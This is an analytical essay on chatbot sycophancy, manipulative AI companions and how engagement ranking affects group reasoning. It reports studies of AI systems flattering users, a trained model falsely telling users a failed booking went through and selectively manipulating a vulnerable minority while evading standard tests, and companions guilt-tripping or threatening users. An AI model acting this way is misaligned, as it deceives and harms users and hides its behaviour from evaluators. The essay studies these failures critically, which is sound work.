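Here β stands for how hard the company pushes the model towards high rewards.

| β | Agrees 20% of the time before training | Agrees 0.1% of the time before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.74% |

Raters who are almost indifferent can therefore produce a model that usually agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues note an exception, shown in the last column. If a model is already confident of the right answer, training has little agreement to amplify, so sycophancy should be a bigger problem for questions about the council's motives than for simple sums. In practice, rewards also vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. Under strong optimisation pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the corrections, even if corrections score higher on average.

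Maynard (2026) reports in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models chose convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones a non-trivial fraction of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had recognised a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

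The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and outsiders can't test how much the ratings contributed by retraining the model without them.

The problem got through testing because the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' approval. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because sycophancy tends to make them like it more.

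A thumbs-up records what pleased a user when they gave it. People usually give it straight after reading an answer, before they have acted on the advice or heard another side. So although it is an explicit judgement, unlike a click or a minute of viewing, it may not reflect a preference they would endorse later.

### Singling out the susceptible

An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), showed that training on such ratings could go much further wrong. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book a flight or another ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users gave the model lower ratings when it mentioned the error, and it learned to tell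 them that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

In another task, users discussed personal problems as they would with a therapist. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of them reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the rest. The background descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the researchers left out those hints and the two groups differed in other ways.

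Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference between this model and the original. An average can easily hide such targeting. If a model behaves badly with all of the 2% of users and nobody else, its overall rate of bad behaviour rises by only two percentage points.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data had little effect in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then learned to steer people away from booking.

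The experiment shows that a model can find a small group of users who reward harm even if no one tells it to look for them, so a low average rate of sycophancy is less reassuring. It can't show how many real people would reward harm, because the researchers programmed some users to do so.

### Taking the user's side

The best evidence on real people concerns personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In a set of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

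The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The top human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions the model endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the answers better and were 13% more willing to use the model again.

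The experiment compared approval with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. No one had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in situations where Reddit readers had already found the person at fault, and approval had larger effects.

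The study measured all outcomes immediately, and the "dependence" in the paper's title mostly means that people said they were willing to come back. Still, people preferred the adviser that made them surer of themselves, and in the imagined cases that confidence contradicted the judgment of most readers.

### Why people may not be on guard

People routinely look for reasons to doubt what others tell them. Maynard argues that chatbots may bypass this habit, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently has usually studied it, and a person who helps patiently gives up their time. A language model can easily produce fluent, patient text whether or not the content is right. It also has no visible commission to earn, so it doesn't arouse the suspicion that a salesman does. Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals" because they are real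 but don't show what they would show in a person.

Some users also rely on chatbots to check arguments for them. If Dana asks a chatbot whether the developer video makes a good argument, she is relying on it instead of her own vigilance. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed, because they use chatbots more and trust themselves to notice mistakes.

He acknowledges that direct tests are still lacking. One study he cites found that people who use AI more tend to score lower on critical thinking, but people who think less critically may be more drawn to AI.

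One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing Maynard's account. They gave participants the same replies but told some that an AI had written them and others that a person had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced them about as much as the supposed person's. Lower trust therefore gave them little protection, as Maynard might expect. But the similar influence also suggests that much of the effect comes from hearing agreement, whatever its source. The effect was stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective, which fits Maynard's account better.

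People may also adapt. Maynard notes that people learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century, and they could learn to discount a chatbot's praise if they got clear feedback when it was wrong.

### When agreement misleads a careful reasoner

Flattery can mislead someone who weighs evidence perfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this by simulating conversations between a chatbot and a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

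To apply their model to the pool, suppose the council has no plan to sell the land, and Dana starts out 50% sure that it does. Each day brings two new facts. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards a sale if the council is planning one, and a 2/5 chance if it isn't. Dana tells the chatbot what she suspects, and it reports one of the two facts. If that fact points towards a sale, she multiplies her odds that one is planned by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5. If it points the other way, she divides them by 1.5.

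| Facts for a sale minus facts against | Dana's odds of a sale | Her confidence in a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 12 | 130 | 99% |

An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random. Only 40% of the facts it reports point towards a sale, so Dana gradually learns the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks whichever fact supports what she has just said. Even if it never lies, it can find at least one true fact pointing towards a sale on 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of days. As long as Dana voices suspicion, most of the facts she hears will support it, and she will voice it more often as she grows more suspicious. If she had begun by defending the council, the same chatbot would probably have led her to the truth.

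Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false answer. Very few did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered them and could invent facts. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was higher than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

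These users reasoned perfectly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot was impartial. The researchers also simulated users who knew that it might flatter them and estimated how often it did. Far fewer of these users went wrong, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, more still did than with an impartial chatbot. More frequent flattery was easier to detect, so it misled fewer of them. Wary users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

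The remaining risk for a wary user is small. Suppose she starts at 50% and knows how sycophantic chatbots tend to be. Probability theory then implies that, averaged over those chatbots, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99. The figure of one half therefore depends on the user trusting the chatbot more than she should. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

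Real people don't update their beliefs so neatly, and Dana can also ask a neighbour or read the council's minutes. The simulation shows how selective agreement can mislead people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Reports of "AI psychosis"

Journalists use "AI psychosis" for cases in which people's delusions begin or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. The evidence for these cases comes from press reports rather than the simulation. Chandra and colleagues cite reports that the Human Line Project, which collects such accounts, had documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths and had led to lawsuits.

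In one case, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chat transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him but continued to get worse.

Transcripts like these are good evidence that a chatbot can encourage a delusion. The counts are much weaker evidence that chatbots make psychosis more common, because they depend on who comes forward and have no comparison group. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would develop psychosis each year even without a chatbot, and someone who is already becoming unwell may talk to one for hours. To establish an increase, researchers would have to follow similar people with different levels of chatbot use and compare their medical records.

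### Companions that resist a goodbye

A chatbot can also capture a person's time. Users of companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, sometimes say they are leaving, so researchers can see what happens when someone wants to stop.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when users say goodbye. GPT-4o played the users and said goodbye 200 times on each app. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can be built without these tactics.

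De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other tactics, but enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. This is a clear gap between what people did and what they said they wanted, although they stayed less than a minute and a half longer on average, with a companion they had only just met.

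Longer relationships can involve stronger pressure. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes interviews with 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions kept asking follow-up questions, demanded reassurance and picked quarrels. One threatened suicide when a young woman tried to break up with it. Another would block its user after an argument, and she used up her free messages trying to win it back, so she had to pay for more.

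The study had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted about their relationships, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. It also can't show why a companion behaves this way. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a mentally ill character from a book, so the model may have been imitating fiction without having been trained to keep users.

Some participants valued their companions. One thought his was worth $40 because the conversations helped his mental health. Chen and Hiniker also cite earlier research suggesting that companions can reduce loneliness, and a randomised trial in which companions took time and energy away from some groups' relationships with other people.

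### What companies gain

How a company charges affects what it gains from a longer conversation. With a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of chat uses computing power and brings in no money, so the company mainly wants the customer to renew. Longer use does bring in money if the company sells advertising, as on a feed, or caps free messages and charges for more. But under all of these models the company benefits when people want to come back to the chatbot, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people want to come back more.

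Advertising alone doesn't explain the companion apps' behaviour. Of the five that pressured users, three carried advertisements (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai), and those three included the worst two and the best. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from that of their other differences.

Manipulation can also drive customers away. In De Freitas and colleagues' final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. Flattery is less likely to provoke this reaction, since Cheng and colleagues' participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Competition may therefore drive out needy or coercive farewells but not flattery. It should work better against flattery where customers can check the results, as programmers can when they run their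 code.

Memory of past chats could strengthen these effects. Users of companion chatbots told Chen and Hiniker that they felt closer to a chatbot that recalled small details about them. Stored chats could also contain the kind of cues that Williams and colleagues' model used to identify susceptible users. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but so far has no evidence that it does so broadly. Memory could also serve Dana's endorsed preferences, for example by reminding her that she had meant to stop at ten.

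### Catching sycophancy before release

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when trial users liked the model. These changes address the mistakes it had described, but OpenAI did not report how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update in either of its two accounts, so readers cannot judge from them how much the model improved.

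OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, since advice that backfires should eventually lower satisfaction. It works less well for beliefs that are never tested. If a chatbot convinces Dana that the council is corrupt, she may remain satisfied with the chatbot for years.

A more direct test would be to ask a model the same question several times, changing only the user's stated opinion. The model should give the same assessment of the pool closure whether Dana says she suspects the council or trusts it. Given Williams and colleagues' results, testers would need to repeat this with many kinds of user and chat history, and check the groups for which the model does worst as well as the average.

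Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward during training. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic, so any sycophancy the model started with remains. The method also requires the company to know which of its users' beliefs are false, which is much easier to judge for beliefs about arithmetic than for beliefs about a town council's motives.

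## What does captivating content do to a group's ability to reason?

Towns, juries and electorates have to reach beliefs and decisions together by pooling what their members know and arguing about it. This collective reasoning can succeed even when most members are wrong, provided they are wrong in different ways. Captivating content can make everyone wrong in the same way. Personalised content can instead leave people with so little in common that they can't use what their neighbours know.

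### Why a group can beat its members

Suppose the repair of the town's swimming pool will take 10 weeks, and three residents guess 6, 9 and 18. They are off by 4, 1 and 8 weeks, but their average guess is 11, which is off by only one. The low guesses cancel most of the high one. An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem states how much a group gains in this way:

squared error of the group's average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

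The variance is the average squared distance between the guesses and the group's own average. For the three residents, the identity gives 1 = 27 − 26. The identity follows from algebra, so it holds for any set of guesses, and the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members.

Now suppose all three watch a confident video that puts the repair at 14 weeks, and they revise their guesses.

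| | Guesses | Average squared individual error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 6, 9, 18 | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| After the video | 13, 14, 15 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 16 |

After the video, the residents are more accurate on average, but the group is much less accurate. A study that tested people individually would show an improvement.

But variety doesn't always help. If the first and third residents had guessed 0 and 24, the variance would have risen from 26 to 98, but the individual errors would have risen just as much and the group would still be off by one week. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, looked for a link between variety and accuracy in the guesses of Brazilian science students. On average, the students guessed that a 22.4-centimetre paper strip was 22.0 centimetres long, about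 2% too low, and that a 784-page book had 561 pages, 28% too low.

Nobre and Fontanari drew thousands of random groups from these guesses and found that the more varied groups were hardly more accurate. This is weak evidence about groups from different backgrounds, because every group came from the same pool of students. When students guessed the number of sweets in a jar, random groups of five were more likely than larger groups to come within 5% of the truth. Most students shared the error of guessing too low, so a large group's answer was reliably too low, while a small group's was sometimes close by chance.

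### A thousand people who count as ten

If people's errors are correlated, adding more people soon stops helping. For *n* people whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average is about as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

| People | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
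| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

A thousand people whose errors correlate at 0.1 provide about as much information as ten people whose errors are independent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same example. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already derived upper limits on what dependent sources can add and called them "remarkably low".

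A small shared error is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose residents' own guesses about the repair are typically off by three weeks in either direction, and a video they have all seen adds the same error of about one week to every guess. The variances are 9 and 1, so the shared error accounts for a tenth of the total variance and the correlation is 0.1. Averaging a thousand guesses shrinks the personal errors to less than a day, but the shared error of a week remains however many guesses are averaged.

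Engagement ranking could easily produce such shared errors. A post that interests only anglers will reach only them, but one that appeals to a bias nearly everyone has can reach the whole town and push everyone in the same direction. If the post is accurate, this wide reach does good. A chatbot that gives millions of people similar answers can also push them in the same direction.

Visible popularity can make a group's reasoning worse. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who learn what others have guessed usually move towards the most common values, so a biased crowd agrees more closely on a wrong answer. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that other experiments found that social influence improved both group and individual guesses. Listening to others helps when the people who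 influence the group know more than the rest, which a like count doesn't show.

### When people share too little

Personalisation can produce the opposite problem. Suppose half the town sees posts suggesting that the repair will take 4 weeks, and the other half sees posts suggesting 16. If people believe the posts they see, everyone is wrong by six weeks, but a poll that averaged their guesses would give the correct answer of 10 weeks. In the identity's terms, the average squared individual error and the variance are both 36, so the group's error is zero.

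A public meeting would do much worse than the pollster, because it relies on people exchanging reasons. A plumber who knows how long filters take to arrive can correct her neighbours only if they accept that the pool closed because of a filter. Neighbours who have seen only the story about a developer will take her explanation for an excuse. Averaging also isn't possible for many of the questions that divide people, since there is no midpoint between answers like a cracked filter and a secret land sale.

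People who argue also need to know roughly what the others think. A study led by William Brady on the social network Bluesky, around the 2024 American election, found that engagement-based ranking made users worse at perceiving social norms (Northwestern University, 2026). Someone who overestimates how extreme the other side is may see no point in meeting with them.

Shared error and missing common ground need different remedies, and each remedy can make the other problem worse. People can reduce shared error by forming their views separately and from different sources. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* models this in animal groups. In the model, a cue that every member perceives dominates a large group's decisions, and dividing the group into subgroups can restore some accuracy. But a town divided into subgroups that never talk to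 each other is already fragmented.

A platform could show everyone the same front page to restore common ground, but then everyone would share its mistakes. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* describes adding random posts to personalised feeds. This widens what each person sees, but it doesn't give any two people the same thing to discuss.

The two aims conflict less if people share the evidence but interpret it independently. Everyone in town could read the inspector's report, write down an estimate in private, and only then hear what others think. An error in the report would still mislead them all, but they would at least know which document to check.

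### Five ways to rank the same posts

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested how ranking affects accuracy and agreement. They registered their plans in advance and recruited 1,500 Americans in two waves. A peer-reviewed version, published in 2026 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, reports the same main findings.

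In the first wave, 500 people voted up, voted down or passed on 72 short argumentative posts. Three of the six topics were predictions that could soon be checked, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record (it was). The other three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. In the second wave, 1,000 new people rated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, saw three posts about it, and rated their belief again. Burton and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings of the posts.

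| Ranking | The three posts it showed |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes, up and down combined |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the viewer's own political side |
| Bridging | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those that the other side upvoted and the viewer's own side passed on |

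Bridging aims at agreement between the sides. The intelligence-based ranking aims at accuracy, by showing people arguments that their own side tends to neglect.

Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 100 people from each condition. They calculated how far the posts had changed each group's error, its members' average error and, on matters of opinion, the variance of their beliefs. The table shows how often a group with the column's ranking did better than a group with the row's. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

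| Compared with | Bridging, on consensus | Intelligence-based, on group accuracy | Intelligence-based, on individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement but less than random posts. One possible reason is that the rule ranked posts only by the balance of support between the two sides, so a post that few people on either side liked could still rank first. Because this is a crude form of bridging, the result is only weak evidence of how bridging works in live feeds.

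The intelligence-based ranking did better, but on accuracy it did much worse than plain engagement-based ranking. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 figures, that is true only when the comparison is with personalised engagement-based ranking.

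These results are too weak to show that plain engagement makes people accurate. Everyone with that ranking saw the same three posts on each topic, so its success on the three predictions depended on nine posts. If most of them argued for what later occurred, the ranking would appear to improve accuracy. Each condition also had only about 200 people, and redrawing groups from them 10,000 times adds no new evidence, which is why Burton and colleagues avoided significance tests on the groups. Their bar for "partial support" was also low, since a ranking had only to beat one rival in more than 51% of comparisons.

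The result for personalised engagement is more consistent. On average, its users ended up with less consensus and less accurate beliefs than users of any other ranking. Yet they gave the posts they saw the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful. As with the flattering GPT-4o update, the problem did not show up in users' approval. People with the plain engagement ranking, by contrast, found the posts they saw the least civil and the most emotional.

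So the problem here seems to come less from counting reactions than from showing people what their own side already likes. The experiment measured beliefs immediately after participants saw a few posts, and they couldn't leave for a more enjoyable app. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen says a better algorithm has little value if users just leave the platform.

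### A platform of simulated users

Some of these faults may arise without engagement ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each had a personality based on a real respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news stories, reposted other users' posts and chose whom to follow.

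The users soon sorted themselves by party. Only about 8% of follows crossed party lines, going by the paper's index of segregation. A tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and more partisan users tended to have slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg overstate the case when they say that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation, because half of each feed consisted of strangers' posts that the software favoured for being widely reposted. The version that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test. In that version, the most popular user's following fell from 203 to 56, so the ranking had caused much of the inequality. But the parties stayed just as separate, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

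They tried five other changes, in more extreme forms than a real company would adopt. Showing people more posts from the other party did almost nothing. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced division the most. It raised the share of links across party lines to about 13% and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but it also concentrated attention slightly more.

The simulation shows that posting, reposting and following can be enough to separate the parties, at least among simulated users like these, but it can't establish that this is what separates real people. A language model asked to play a Republican may imitate the Republicans in its training data, who are probably more partisan than most. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other models, but this is only mildly reassuring because, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out, language models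 tend to make the same errors. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

Comparing simulations with human results is a better check. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users and tested ways to get them to engage with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. Another method, adding more news, had a comparable human study. The simulated effect was in the same direction and, allowing for the amount of news added, roughly the same size. This is encouraging for using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people first, but it doesn't validate simulated beliefs or a simulated social network that takes thousands of steps to form.

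### Could bad reasoning feed on itself?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in a 2026 essay that AI could make society's reasoning much better or much worse than it has ever been. As models produce and pass on more of what people read, ideas will compete faster, and attention-grabbing ones may increasingly beat truthful ones. Forethought also expects early changes, good or bad, to reinforce themselves, because people rely on good information and tools to recognise better ones and may lose that ability if what they have is bad. Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, including its errors.

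As with the many drafts of the pool story, faster competition favours falsehood only where gripping accounts tend to be less accurate. The argument about reinforcement also depends on how much further error each round of error causes, which nobody has estimated. If this multiplier is 0.9, about a third of the original error is left after ten rounds. If it is 1.1, the error grows to 2.6 times its original size. Forethought gives good reasons to think that errors cause later errors, but not that the multiplier is above one.

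Forethought accepts that deceiving people takes effort and that people learn to distrust bad sources, both of which limit deception. It expects AI to weaken these limits by reducing the effort and changing things faster than humans adapt. This is the part of the argument most open to doubt, since Forethought itself proposes AI tools that would trace claims to their origin and flag manipulative language. If those tools work, they could help people adapt faster.

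Daniel Kokotajlo made a related argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, written when GPT-3 was new. He expected political movements and religions to use AI to win over outsiders and keep their own members loyal. The largest groups would have the most money and data, and so the best tools, which would leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. He expected slow progress, improving defences, and "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He still thought this was important, because even a slight decline in a society's reasoning would make it slightly worse at noticing every other danger.

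The essay's evidence that a decline had already begun is mostly Kokotajlo's own impression of the previous decade, which also supports his doubt that truth would win if every side had equally good tools. His prediction of fewer ideologies is shaky too. A reader replied that the number might stay the same while each ideology became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had perhaps been wrong to stress the number.

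In another exchange beneath the essay, a commenter called values "attractive" if they tend to win when people try to persuade one another. One hope is that people would also endorse these values, because thoughtful people find better versions of their values more attractive. But if new technology changes which values win, people have reason to care which technology they get. Kokotajlo replied that even without new technology, it is unclear why attractive values should be good. He added that reality corrects beliefs more readily than it corrects values.

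As with screen time, it makes sense to ask people in advance which kinds of influence they would accept. Dana might agree to let a well-informed opponent change her mind about public land, but not to let a program do so after testing a thousand appeals to her loneliness. Her answer would still reflect earlier influences, but not the program's, because she would give it before encountering the program.

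The culture chapter of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching argument. It treats beliefs and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed people to hold them and pass them on, and communities that adopted very harmful ones tended to lose out to others, which limited the damage. If AI systems can create, select and transmit culture themselves, harmful variants could spread without that limit and change too fast for people to develop resistance. Kulveit and colleagues also warn of superstimuli far stronger than today's social media.

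An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data. A few lines of prompting can now produce a similar persona in another company's model. This shows that a pattern can survive by being easy for models to reproduce. But people spread Sydney because it fascinated them, and companies now adjust their models to suppress it.

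That is still far from a culture that doesn't need people. An AI-generated video that nobody watches earns nothing, so its producer still depends on a human audience. That would change if AI systems controlled much of the economy, but this is a separate argument in the same paper and needs its own evidence. The old limit also never protected people very well, since a harmful custom could last for centuries before it ruined the community that practised it.

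Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out protest, political conflict and the public's ability to think about what is happening to it. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss education, criticism and moderation as ways people steer culture. But they say little about organised opposition, and it would be strange if none arose. Jedlička's historical cases show that societies push back against technologies, but not that they do so in time or in the right direction, and an angry campaign against AI can itself be an engagement-optimised narrative.

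Repeated surveys could show whether a public is getting worse at reasoning, and how. Each year, researchers would ask a fresh sample to predict events of similar difficulty, and record individual error and the variance of the predictions separately. If the group's error rose while the variance fell, people would increasingly be making the same mistakes. If individual error and variance rose together while the group's average stayed accurate, the public would be fragmenting, and polls that report only the average would not show this.

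## Can platforms rank by something better than engagement?

A platform could change how it ranks posts without changing its users or the posts themselves. Researchers have tried this on real feeds, mostly with browser extensions that reorder posts before users see them. Some of the new rankings made people slightly less hostile towards their political opponents, but none detectably improved people's knowledge of the news.

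### What a feed could reward

The simplest alternative is chronological order, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows and involves no prediction. It doesn't reward posts for provoking replies, but it favours accounts that post constantly. When Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

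A service can also ask a sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time, then train a model to predict the answers for other users and posts. The ranking formula uses these predictions alongside predicted likes and replies, or in place of them. This brings the ranking closer to what people say they value, but it can also narrow what they see. The list Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's own ranking, but also fewer tweets by users' political opponents.

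Bridging favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. One method is to estimate how much each side values a post and rank by the lower figure. A post that scores 3 with both sides then ranks above one that scores 5 with one side and 1 with the other, even though both average 3. This rule also avoids a flaw in the version that Burton and colleagues tested in the laboratory, where a post could come first because both sides were equally indifferent to it.

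The estimates can come from real reactions. CNetS, a research group at Indiana University, designed a version that promotes posts with positive reactions from a politically varied audience and demotes posts that provoke toxic ones. X's Community Notes uses a similar principle to choose which corrections to show.

Language models can instead score what a post says. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates text for qualities such as curiosity and insult. One of their formulas is:

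score = constructive qualities − ½ × manipulative qualities − ½ × toxic qualities

Each term is an average of several ratings. The constructive qualities are reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The manipulative ones include fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and the toxic ones include insults and threats.

The table applies these methods to three posts about the closed swimming pool, with invented figures.

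| Post | Age | Predicted "worth my time", out of 5 | Approval from council's supporters and critics, out of 5 | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's repair notice | 6 hours | 3.8 | 4 and 2 | 0.1 |
| Video blaming a developer | 2 hours | 3.1 | 1 and 5 | −0.2 |
| Parent asking why the filter takes so long | 4 hours | 3.4 | 4 and 4 | 0.5 |

The video ranks first in chronological order, the repair notice ranks first under the survey method, and the parent's question ranks first under both bridging and the text score. The table has no column for whether a post is true.

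A user can also steer a feed in plain words. If Dana writes "less national politics, more about what's on in town this week", a language model can score each post by how well it fits her request. This is the same method as scoring posts for values a researcher has chosen, except that Dana supplies the definition. On Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, anyone can build a feed that other people can use. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends posts about academic papers.

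Such controls only help people who use them. Stray and colleagues' project aimed to find good defaults because "most people won't use controls", according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. X already lets users switch to a chronological feed, yet about three-quarters of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had been using the default. But most people set screen-time limits when Allcott and colleagues walked them through it, so many more people might use a control if they saw it when they opened the app than if it were in a settings menu.

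### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In the summer of 2024, researchers used a language model to find hostile political posts on X and move them within users' feeds. *Science* published the results in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes the experiment in more detail.

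The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. A browser extension sent the posts in their feeds to a server, where the model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a tenth of what participants saw met that standard.

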